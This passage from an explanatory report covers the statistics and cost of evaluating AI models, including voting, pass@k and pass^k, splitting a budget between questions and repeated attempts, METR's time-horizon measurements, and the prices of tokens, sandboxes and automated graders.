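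Voting identifies the answer the model gives most often, which may be wrong. With two possible answers, more votes make the majority more likely to be right if the correct answer has a probability above 50%, and more likely to be wrong if it is below 50% (Aksu, 2026, *Odds Law*). With three or more, the correct answer can win with less than half of the votes, as long as it is the most frequent.

In an experiment by Dufour and colleagues, voting over 50 attempts raised a model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 63.3%, for a single answer without randomness, to 77.7%. Collecting more votes would not have fixed the results of a weaker model classifying chemical reactions, which scored at most 6.9% with voting at any temperature, compared with 31.9% for always choosing the most common class.

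Majority voting saturates even more sharply than pass@k when used to compare models. If one model answers a question correctly 55% of the time and another 95%, both score 100% on it with enough votes. The models' scores then differ only on questions where one model's most frequent answer is right and the other's is wrong. An evaluator should use this metric if the finished product will take a vote, with the same number of votes as the product.

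### A test with eleven models

Hariri and colleagues measured how much the choice of metric affects a ranking. They tested eleven entries, all small or medium-sized open models, including one model at three levels of reasoning effort. Each entry attempted every question 80 times in four 30-question maths competitions (AIME'24, AIME'25, HMMT'25 and BrUMO'25). The reference ranking used each entry's average accuracy over all 80 attempts.

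They then redrew the 80 columns of the results table at random, with repeats allowed, 100,000 times. For each redrawn table they recorded how many attempts per question each metric needed before its ranking converged on the reference. The table compares average accuracy with the fastest of pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8:

| Competition | Average accuracy: mean attempts per question | Fastest pass@k: mean attempts per question |
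|---|---|---|
| HMMT'25 | 44.2 | 69.5 |
| BrUMO'25 | 27.1 | 48.5 |
| AIME'24 | settled within 75 | often did not settle within 80 |
| AIME'25 | did not reliably settle within 80 | did not reliably settle within 80 |

Pass@k took 57% more attempts on HMMT'25 and 79% more on BrUMO'25. For eleven models and 30 questions, the difference on HMMT'25 is about 8,300 attempts.

One close pair can prevent an exact match, so Hariri and colleagues also used Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The ranking by average accuracy passed 0.9 within ten attempts per question on all four competitions. With eleven models, a τ of 0.9 means that about three of the 55 pairs are in the wrong order. Most of the remaining attempts were needed to order those last few pairs correctly. Pass^k and two related metrics, which give credit when at least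 a certain share of k attempts succeed, also agreed less well with the reference than average accuracy did.

### What the Bayesian score adds

Hariri and colleagues present these results as an advantage of their Bayesian score. With a uniform prior, however, that score ranks models exactly as average accuracy does, as the first section mentioned. If a is the average accuracy over N attempts per question, the Bayesian score for right-or-wrong answers is

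(1 + N × a) / (N + 2).

The formula adds the same constant and multiplies by the same positive number for every model, so it can't change their order. The 44.2 and 27.1 attempts in the table therefore also apply to ordinary averaging, and an evaluator who only wants a ranking can use that simpler method.

This equivalence holds only when every model gets the same number of attempts per question. The formula pulls scores towards 50%, more strongly when N is small. A model that scores 60% with five attempts per question gets a Bayesian score of 57.1%, while one that scores 59% with 100 attempts gets 58.8% and ranks higher.

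A prior based on earlier results can also change the ranking. Hariri and colleagues simulated eight models and an updated version of each, then used up to 16 attempts per question by the old version as the prior for the new one. This improved the ranking when the new versions had made only a few attempts. With a lot of old data, it eventually made the ranking worse than the uniform prior did, because the old results outweighed the new ones. The true order of the models had changed in about 86% of the simulated updates, so too strong a prior would preserve an outdated ranking.

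### Whether the test was fair to pass@k

The experiment used average accuracy for its reference ranking, which gives that metric an advantage. With more attempts, a ranking by average accuracy approaches the reference, but a ranking by pass@k may not, because the two metrics can rank models differently even with unlimited attempts. Suppose one model succeeds half the time on each of two questions, while another always succeeds on the first and succeeds 10% of the time on the second. The second model leads on average accuracy, 55% to 50%, but the first leads on pass@8, 99.6% to 78.5%.

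Hariri and colleagues report that pass@4 and pass@8 did not converge at all. Noise could be the cause, but those metrics may also have settled on a different order from the ranking they were compared with, and so been counted as failures. A fairer test would compare each metric with its own ranking from all 80 attempts.

The simulation with known success probabilities, which the previous section used for its two close models, partly answers this objection. According to Hariri and colleagues, all the metrics eventually reached the same ranking in that simulation, but pass@k and its variants took longer. Because the final ranking was the same, it can't explain the delay, so this result is better evidence that pass@k needs more attempts. The result also fits the calculation with the easy and hard questions, where pass@8 took twice as many attempts when the better model led on both. The exact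 savings of 25 attempts on HMMT'25 and 21 on BrUMO'25 are less reliable because they depend on the choice of reference.

### When an evaluator still needs pass@k or pass^k

Pass@k is the right measure when someone can try several times and recognise a success. Chen and colleagues used it for programs that automatic tests could check, so a user could generate many and keep one that passed. It also suits some safety tests, since an attacker who can retry may need to get past a model's safeguards only once. These tests often involve very small probabilities, which a later section covers. A high pass@k is of little use to someone who can't reliably tell which attempt succeeded. Milletarì and Kundu add that retries may be impractical for long tasks that use a lot of computing power.

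Developers also compare pass@k with average accuracy to find problems that a model can solve but usually doesn't. A large difference suggests that further training could help the model solve them more often, but Milletarì and Kundu note that pass@k neither predicts performance after training nor sets a limit on it.

Pass^k is for tasks that have to succeed every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that handles refund requests. If customers with the same kind of request get different outcomes, average accuracy may hide the problem. Two agents can both complete 80% of attempts, one by always succeeding on the same 80% of tasks and the other by succeeding 80% of the time on every task. Their pass^8 scores are 80% and 17%. The first agent may be easier to deploy, since the airline can learn which requests to send to a person.

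Pass^k is the chance of succeeding on all k attempts at the same randomly chosen task, not the chance of completing k different tasks. GPT-4o's 25% on τ-bench is for eight attempts at one task. If eight customers each brought a task drawn independently from the benchmark, the chance of completing all eight would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The airline needs the first figure if it cares about repeated requests, and the second if it cares about a day's mixed work.

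Pass^k is also very sensitive to failures that have nothing to do with the model. In one trial, Khanal and colleagues excluded 46 of 1,368 agent runs that failed because a free service had reached its daily limit. If 3% of a perfect agent's runs failed this way at random, its average accuracy would drop to 97%, but its pass^8 would drop to 78%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* therefore checks each run for problems such as exhausted credit or a crashed test environment before calculating reliability.

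Runs can also depend on one another. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that shared conditions, such as the state of a cache, make runs succeed or fail together and raise pass^k above its value for independent runs. An agent that benefits from a favourable cache on all eight test runs may be less consistent in use. Evaluators can reduce this risk by resetting the environment for each run and spreading the runs over different days.

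An evaluator can calculate average accuracy, pass@8 and pass^8 from the same 16 attempts per question. The evaluator can then rank the models by average accuracy and use pass@8 or pass^8 to check whether the leading model meets the product's needs. If the product requires a pass^8 of at least 90%, for example, a model with the same success probability on every question would need to succeed on 98.7% of attempts.

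## Dividing the budget between questions and repeats

An evaluator who can pay for 1,000 attempts could ask a model 1,000 questions once each, or 200 questions five times each. The two plans cost the same to run but don't give equally precise scores. The better choice depends on whether the questions or the model's own randomness cause more of the uncertainty, and on what a new question costs.

### Data noise and prediction noise

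Suppose a model makes R attempts at each of N questions, and the questions are a random sample from a large family of similar ones. The variance of its average accuracy is

Var = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) / N.

The term σ_b² is the variance in success probability between questions. It produces data noise, because another sample would contain a different mix of easy and hard questions. The term μ_w is the within-question variance, p(1 − p), averaged over questions, and it produces prediction noise. Extra questions reduce both kinds of noise, because N divides both terms, while repeats reduce only prediction noise.

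When answers are graded right or wrong, σ_b² and μ_w add up to p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average success probability, so at a given score, more data noise means less prediction noise.

In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so σ_b² is 1/12 and μ_w is 1/6. Two attempts per question cut the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises raising R until μ_w/R is much smaller than σ_b².

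An evaluator can estimate both terms from any results table with at least two attempts per question. In the first section's invented table, the model answered questions A to D correctly in 100%, 60%, 20% and 0% of five attempts each. Averaging q(1 − q) × 5/4 over the four questions, where q is the share correct, gives 0.125 for μ_w. The four shares have a variance of 0.197, but some of that is chance variation from making only five attempts per question. Subtracting μ_w/5 leaves 0.172 for σ_b². The standard error is then 27 points with one attempt per question, 22 with five, and 21 with unlimited attempts.

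Skipping the subtraction can ruin a comparison between two similar models, where the true data noise is small. Wang checked this with two models that had each answered every maths problem in MATH500 1,000 times. Without the subtraction, estimates from only five answers per question had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### One score, two error bars

If the evaluator cares only about the exact questions on the benchmark, the variance excludes data noise and equals μ_w/(N × R). Wang's example is a driving test whose questions are public. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a wider ability, so the full formula applies to them.

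*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart the two error bars can be. The researchers gave 16 models the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a programming exercise site that judges solutions automatically. Each model attempted every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one. The researchers dropped one problem that had missing answers, leaving 99 problems and 15,840 attempts.

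With the detailed prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%. The width of its 95% interval depends on what the evaluator assumes:

| Assumption | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Only these 99 problems matter | 4.1 points |
| All 495 attempts are independent | 8.6 points |
| The problems stand for others of the same kind | 18.2 points |

The middle row pools all the attempts as if each were a separate question, the mistake that Miller warns against. Across 14 models (Zhou and colleagues left two out of their summary figures because they ran with different settings), the pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for problems of this kind and 1.96 times too wide for these exact problems. In simulations, pooled intervals contained the true value for the wider family only 60% to 72% of the time, instead of 95%. A bootstrap that resampled whole problems, then attempts within each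 problem, came very close to 95%.

Pooling gets worse as the number of repeats grows. For the wider family, a pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of √(1 + (R − 1)ρ), where R is the number of attempts per question and ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + μ_w) is the intraclass correlation, the share of single-attempt variance that comes from differences between questions. The median ρ in this experiment was 0.744, which gives a factor of 2.0 with five attempts per question and 3.9 with twenty.

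Zhou and colleagues also compared neighbouring models on their leaderboard, redrawing the same problems for both models each time. They could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs at the 95% level. The top three models, at 86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%, were statistically indistinguishable from their neighbours. The data fixed the exact rank of only one of the 16 models.

Questions that come in groups can add less precision than the same number of independent questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones would.

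### The most that repeats can achieve

Compared with one attempt per question, endless repeats would divide the variance by 1 + μ_w/σ_b², which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. The median ceiling across models was 1.34. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so endless repeats would narrow the median model's interval by 14%. The narrowing would range from 2% for Qwen-Turbo, with a ceiling of 1.05, to 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, with a ceiling of 1.71.

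The formula also gives the effect of a realistic number of repeats. Here it is for two cases from the LeetCode experiment and for Miller's evenly spread questions:

| Case | μ_w/σ_b² | Narrowing with 2 attempts per question | With 5 | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median model on LeetCode | 0.34 | 7% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash on LeetCode | 0.71 | 11% | 18% | 23% |
| Evenly spread success probabilities | 2 | 18% | 32% | 42% |

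Asking five times as many questions once each would take the same number of attempts as asking each question five times, and it would narrow the interval by 55% in every case.

Repeats helped so little on LeetCode because the models rarely had mixed results. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems. The ceiling was similar with the minimal prompt, at 1.29, and usually stayed between 1.25 and 1.44 when Zhou and colleagues used random sets of 50 problems. However, they only tested a temperature of 0.3, lower than the 0.6 to 1.0 common in studies with many attempts. More randomness would probably raise the ceiling, as would a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

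Some repeats are still useful, because one attempt per question isn't enough to separate the variance between questions from the variance between attempts at the same question. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three attempts per question. When they estimated the ceiling from such a pilot on half of the problems, it differed from the ceiling on the other half by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. That is a large error when the median ceiling is only 0.34 above 1, but the estimate is accurate enough to distinguish a benchmark where repeats are nearly useless from one where they could halve the error.

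### When a new question costs more than an attempt

If extra questions were free, the evaluator should always ask new ones instead of repeating old ones. But someone has to write each question, check the answer and make sure that models haven't already seen it in training. Let c_p be the cost of a new question and c_g the cost of an attempt. A budget B then pays for

N = B / (c_p + R × c_g)

questions. Putting this into the variance formula gives

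Var = (σ_b² + μ_w/R) × (c_p + R × c_g) / B.

Multiplied out, this has two parts that depend on R. One is σ_b² × c_g × R, which grows with more repeats because they leave less money for questions. The other is μ_w × c_p/R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

R* = √(μ_w × c_p / (σ_b² × c_g)).

Zhou and colleagues use a ratio μ_w/σ_b² of 0.28, from the medians of the two terms, so R* is 0.53 × √(c_p/c_g). If a question costs as much as 100 attempts, the best number of attempts per question is about five. R* reaches 1 when a question costs about 3.5 attempts. Because the number of attempts must be whole, though, the same formula makes a second attempt worthwhile only when a question costs more than about seven attempts.

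The evaluator doesn't need to know these costs precisely. Five attempts per question is the best choice when a question costs as much as about 88 attempts. If the question's true cost were ten times higher, using five attempts would make the interval only 1.3% wider than using the best number, and if it were ten times lower, 9% wider.

Zhou and colleagues' formula covers one model, but a benchmark is usually used to test many, which spreads out the cost of writing it. If m models attempt every question, each round of attempts costs m × c_g, which replaces c_g in the formula. If writing a question costs as much as 88 attempts, the formula then gives five attempts when one model is tested, but only about one attempt per model when twenty are.

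The formula also assumes that the evaluator can choose the number of questions. An evaluator who samples at random from a large existing benchmark has plenty of free questions, so one attempt at each is best. If the evaluation already uses the whole benchmark and no questions can be added, the only option is to add repeats, and the variance ceiling shows how much they can help.

### Comparing two models question by question

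For comparisons between models, Wang finds instead that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so repeats can help a great deal. The conclusions differ because of pairing, which means subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question and averaging the differences.

Suppose model B's success probability is 2 points higher than model A's on every question. A harder set of questions would lower both scores, but B would still lead by 2 points. The questions' shared difficulty cancels out. More generally, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is

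Var = (ω² + (μ_A + μ_B)/R) / N, where ω² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2r × σ_A × σ_B.

Here μ_A and μ_B are the two models' values of μ_w, σ_A² and σ_B² are their values of σ_b², and r is the correlation between their success probabilities across questions. If the same questions are hard for both models, r is close to 1 and ω² is close to zero. Prediction noise doesn't cancel, because the two models' answers are normally sampled independently.

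In the LeetCode experiment with GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, whether data noise or prediction noise is larger can depend on whether the evaluator is measuring one model or comparing both. With one attempt per question, prediction noise contributes 0.096 for the two models together. Without pairing, data noise contributes 0.391, about four times as much. With pairing, data noise falls to 0.196 at a correlation of 0.5 and equals prediction noise at a correlation of about 0.76. At 0.9, it is 0.039, less than half of the prediction noise.

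Repeats still couldn't have shown which of these two models is better at problems of this kind. The models scored 59.6% and 59.0%, and even with a correlation of 0.9 and unlimited attempts at each question, the standard error of the difference would be 2 points. Detecting a gap this small would take many more than 99 questions.

Wang measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and benchmarks, using millions of graded answers. Models with similar overall scores tended to succeed on the same questions, probably because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

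Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows the combined effect of pairing and repeats for two models that score about 50%:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt per question | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many attempts | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt per question | 4 points | 8 points |
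| Paired, averaged over many attempts | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging alone leaves the data noise and pairing alone leaves the prediction noise, but using both lowers the significance threshold from 12 points to between 2 and 4. Achieving the same reduction by adding questions would take 9 to 36 times as many. A gap must be about 1.4 times the threshold to be detected with 80% power.

The effect is strongest when the two models are nearly identical. In another of Wang's examples, two versions of a coding model started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified during training. The standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging 36 attempts per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one attempt. With only one attempt per task, the same reduction would take 18 times as many tasks.

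In the actual comparison, pairing the results of single attempts gave a z-score of 1.7, just short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved copies of each version raised it to 3.5. The formula predicts a similar 3.6 for five independent attempts with this noise ratio, although consecutive copies of a model in training are not quite the same as repeats.

Miller's power formula also accounts for repeated attempts in a paired comparison. With 198 questions, evenly spread success probabilities and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' probabilities, raising the attempts per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 5.7, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5 points for one and ten attempts, which correspond to a correlation of one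 third.)

Pairing requires no extra runs if both models have answered the same questions and the evaluator has the results for each one. When only the overall scores are available, Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one attempt per question, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Two models that score around 50% on 500 questions would then need to be about 4.4 points apart, instead of the 6.2 that an unpaired test requires. The rule is less accurate when models guess on multiple-choice questions.

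### Why a lower temperature doesn't help

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove prediction noise. For example, a model's chance of answering correctly might be spread evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so its chance of being right on each question becomes either 0 or 100%. This removes prediction noise but triples σ_b², the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can no longer reduce any of the variance.

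The average score can also change. If the success probabilities are spread evenly from one third to 100%, the model averages 67% at its normal temperature and 75% at temperature 0.

Wang measured the same shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Besides pairing, the LeetCode experiment's temperature of 0.3 may therefore explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. An evaluator should measure the ratio at the temperature the finished product will use.

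### How far the advice diverges

The table below applies the R* formula to each study's ratio of prediction variance to data variance, to show how the disagreement affects a budget. Neither study reports the resulting values. Wang reports standard errors, so the ratios for the paired comparisons have to be squared. For example, a data standard error one sixth as large as the prediction standard error gives a variance ratio of 36. Both models in a pair attempt each question, so a round of attempts costs 2c_g.

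| What the evaluator measures | Variance ratio | Best R if a question costs 10 attempts | Best R if it costs 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's score, LeetCode (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.34 | 2 | 6 |
| Difference between two models, HumanEval (Wang) | 3–15 | 4–9 | 12–27 |
| Difference between two models, MATH500 (Wang) | at least 4 | at least 4 | at least 14 |
| Difference between two versions in training, SWE-bench Verified (Wang) | 36 | 13 | 42 |

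The best number of attempts per question differs by a factor of seven between the first row and the last, though both rows cover programming problems with automatic tests. The HumanEval range is wide because Wang rounds the standard errors to whole points.

If unused questions are free, asking each question once is best in every row, but repeating questions widens the interval much more in some rows than in others. Asking 200 questions five times each, instead of 1,000 questions once each, doubles the width of the interval for the median model's score on LeetCode but widens it by only 5% for the two versions in training. A developer comparing such versions can therefore repeat a small set of questions with little loss of precision, while someone reporting a single model's score should spend the money on new questions for as long as they are affordable.

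### When the questions are scarce: METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has to rely on a small number of long tasks. It reports an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time. A task's length is how long a human expert needs to do it. METR gives the agent software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve for how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports six independent runs per agent on each task, while a METR note from March 2026 gives eight as the typical number.

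Even near an agent's horizon, most tasks give the same result on every run. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the success probabilities in the mixed third are spread evenly, μ_w is about 0.056 and σ_b² about 0.194. Their ratio is 0.29, almost the same as in the LeetCode experiment. Going from six runs per task to infinitely many would narrow the interval for GPT-5's success rate on tasks of this length by only about 2%. The time horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so the effect on its interval could differ somewhat.

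Adding tasks had a much larger effect. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new version of its task suite with more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer, and reported these estimates for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Task suite | All tasks | Tasks of 8 hours or more | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 170 | 14 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min |
| Version 1.1 | 228 | 31 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

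The top of the interval was 11.5 times the bottom with the original suite and 4.3 times with the new one. The number of tasks may not explain all of the narrowing, since METR also revised or removed many of the old ones. Changing the tasks also moved some estimates considerably, with GPT-5's horizon rising by 55%.

A few tasks can strongly affect the result. When METR left out the 34 publicly available tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks, most of which the model had completed on every attempt, so running them again would have changed little. In its March note, METR says the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction. METR calculates its intervals by redrawing whole families of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts,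 which avoids the pooling mistake.

Long tasks are scarce because someone has to design them and then pay experts to complete them. METR described both steps as very expensive in a January 2026 note. Only five of the 31 longest tasks have times measured from people, and METR estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks across the whole suite have no valid measured time and use a value supplied by an expert instead.

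Errors in these human times also add uncertainty that more agent runs cannot reduce. METR found that 80% of its estimated times are within a factor of four of the true task length. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%.

Comparisons between agents are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, METR wrote in its January note that there is little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

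The intervals widen again as agents become able to complete the longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1 of the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

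## What the attempts cost

The best way to divide a budget depends on the price of an attempt, which in late 2026 can range from a fraction of a cent to tens of dollars. Model providers charge by the token, and they charge more for output (the text a model writes) than for input (the text it reads). Many models reason at length before answering, and providers bill those reasoning tokens as output.

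For a short question with a long solution, output tokens make up almost the whole price. Meta's model Muse Ember costs $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), so a 20,000-token solution to a maths problem costs one cent. A solution of the same length from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at $40 per million, costs 80 cents.

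### Why agents cost more

An agent works in steps, and after each one the software sends the model the whole record of the run so far, so the model reads the early steps repeatedly. Providers reduce the cost with a cache, which stores text the model has already processed so that reading it again is cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a 98% discount for cached input, which lowers the price per million tokens from $8 to $0.16.

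Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and takes 100 turns. Each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record, of which the model writes 400 and its tools return 600. The finished record is only about 105,000 tokens long, but the model has read 5.45 million tokens to produce it. If the cache works perfectly, the run costs:

| Part of the run | Tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | Muse Ember |
|---|---|---|---|
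| New input | 104,000 | $0.83 | $0.010 |
| Cached input | 5,346,000 | $0.86 | $0.021 |
| Output | 40,000 | $1.60 | $0.020 |
| **Total** | | **$3.29** | **$0.052** |

Without the cache, the run would cost about $45 on Fable 5.2, nearly 14 times as much. Cost also grows faster than the number of turns. Doubling the turns to 200 almost quadruples the input and multiplies the total cost by 2.5, even with a perfect cache. The example leaves out the surcharge some providers add for storing text in the cache, which is 25% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

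Real agents can take about as many turns as this one. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 averaged 76 to 103 turns per task on office projects at its three highest effort settings, compared with 55 for the older Opus 4.8. Providers' cache prices therefore greatly affect the cost of an evaluation. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that the average task on Claude Fable 5.1 fell from $5.16 to $3.76 when Anthropic cut its price for cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens.

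### One expensive model and one cheap one

In November 2026, an average task in Artificial Analysis's main index cost $26.54 on Fable 5.2 and $0.14 on Muse Ember, both at maximum effort. Fable 5.2 also scores higher on the index, at 65 compared with 36. Its tokens cost 80 times as much as Muse Ember's, or 40 times for cached input, but its tasks cost 190 times as much, so it must also use several times as many tokens per task.

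These prices are averages that use the index's benchmark weights. The 91 office projects therefore count as much as the 3,000 factual questions, and multiplying $26.54 by the index's 6,252 attempts would not give the total bill. The token counts give a better estimate. Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens, which cost $11,000 at list price. Its 28.3 billion input tokens would cost $226,000 without a cache and about $4,500 if they all came from the cache.

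The effort setting can change the price as much as the choice of model does. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort for $0.98 per task and 58 at maximum effort for $10.04. Among the ten highest-scoring models at the end of October, the cost per task ranged from $0.96 to $13.04.

The most expensive of those ten was Fable 5.1, which had cost $3.76 per task on an earlier version of the index. The new version has harder benchmarks, but part of the increase may come from a change in the calculation. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) described the cost per task as the total bill divided by the number of tasks, without the weights it uses now. An evaluator budgeting from published prices should check which tasks they cover and how the publisher averaged them.

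### Sandboxes, GPUs and graders

Artificial Analysis calculates its cost per task from token prices alone. Agents usually also need a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can run programs without damaging anything else. Artificial Analysis rents sandboxes from a company called e2b.

Some tasks also require the agent to train its own models, which takes graphics processors (GPUs). In MLE-bench, an agent enters 75 past machine-learning competitions and has 24 hours of GPU time for each. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices one pass with OpenAI's older o1-preview model at about $5,500. Of that, $2,700 is for 1,800 hours of GPU time and would not fall if tokens became cheaper.

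Grading is nearly free when a program can check the result, but reports and research projects need a judge, usually another language model. GDP.pdf, the long-document benchmark in Artificial Analysis's index, has 1,275 grading criteria for its 100 tasks. Five attempts per task require 6,375 verdicts for each model tested.

PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code itself, is unusually expensive to grade. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that a human expert could take tens of hours to grade one attempt, so they built an automatic judge. It checks each attempt against an average of 416 criteria and costs about $66 per attempt with OpenAI's o3-mini, or 16 cents per criterion.

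A more expensive judge is not necessarily much better. Starace and colleagues compared judges with human experts using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The o3-mini judge scored 0.83. The judge using the larger o1 model scored 0.84 but costs about $830 per paper by Hugging Face's figures. A GPT-4o-mini judge cost only $8 but scored 0.59, not far above the 0.49 from random verdicts.

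Hugging Face estimates that one PaperBench evaluation costs about $9,500. An agent based on o1 uses about $400 of tokens per paper, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, and grading adds $1,320. GPU time accounts for most of the rest. Starace and colleagues also offer a version that grades the code without running it. This cuts grading costs by about 85%, but o1's results on the two versions correlated at only 0.48.

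### What agent leaderboards have cost

The most detailed public accounts of evaluation costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports results for nine models on nine benchmarks for tasks including coding, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each.

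Costs varied widely around that average. One pass over the cheapest benchmark cost $13 on average, and one over Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, cost more than $450. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected the bill to be about $20,000, half the cost of the whole project.

The scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs its turns, also affects the cost. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577 and scored two percentage points lower. Kapoor and colleagues present this as an effect of the scaffold, but the models differed too, and that may also have contributed to the ninefold difference in cost.

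In 21 of 36 comparisons, paying for a higher reasoning effort setting did not make an agent more accurate. The comparisons used models from 2025, and the high setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens. The 23-point gain for Opus 5.5 suggests that effort matters much more for newer models and harder tasks.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses the leaderboard's records to compare the costs of individual evaluations. One pass through GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning, cost a median of $140 and a maximum of $2,829 before any savings from caching. According to Hugging Face, the most expensive pass was 28.5% accurate, while a different agent reached 57.6% for $1,686. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the average cost per task ranged from 8 cents to $32, depending on the agent.

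Nearly all of these figures are for a single pass. Repeating the evaluations eight times, enough to estimate pass^8, would cost:

| Evaluation | One pass | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, most expensive agent | $2,829 | about $22,600 |
| MLE-bench, o1-preview | about $5,500 | about $44,000 |
| PaperBench, o1 | about $9,500 | about $76,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, all models and benchmarks | about $40,000 | about $320,000 |

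Spending the extra $280,000 on the leaderboard might not make its scores much more precise. If prediction noise and data noise were in the same proportion as for the median model in the LeetCode experiment, eight passes would narrow the interval for one agent's score by only about 12%. The extra passes would be more useful for measuring consistency or comparing similar agents.

Evaluators sometimes also pay for runs that they can't use. After an expensive set of runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that one customer-service scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, and they had to leave out the results. Reading the logs of a small trial first could reveal such a problem while it's still cheap to fix.

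Evaluating language models was expensive even before agents. In 2022, Stanford researchers introduced HELM, which tested language models in 42 scenarios. Hugging Face reports that testing each model cost $85 to $10,926 if it was available through a paid service, and took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours if it was open. Testing 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in total. Developers who evaluate a model throughout its training pay again for each saved copy. The Pythia project released 2,464 copies of its models, saved during training, and testing them all could cost more than training the models did.

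### Cheaper for the same score, more expensive at the top

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether evaluation bills shrink as AI becomes cheaper, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the token prices at the time, then estimates how the cost of reaching a given score changed. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score.

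The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. Over the same period, the price of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. The total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or increased.

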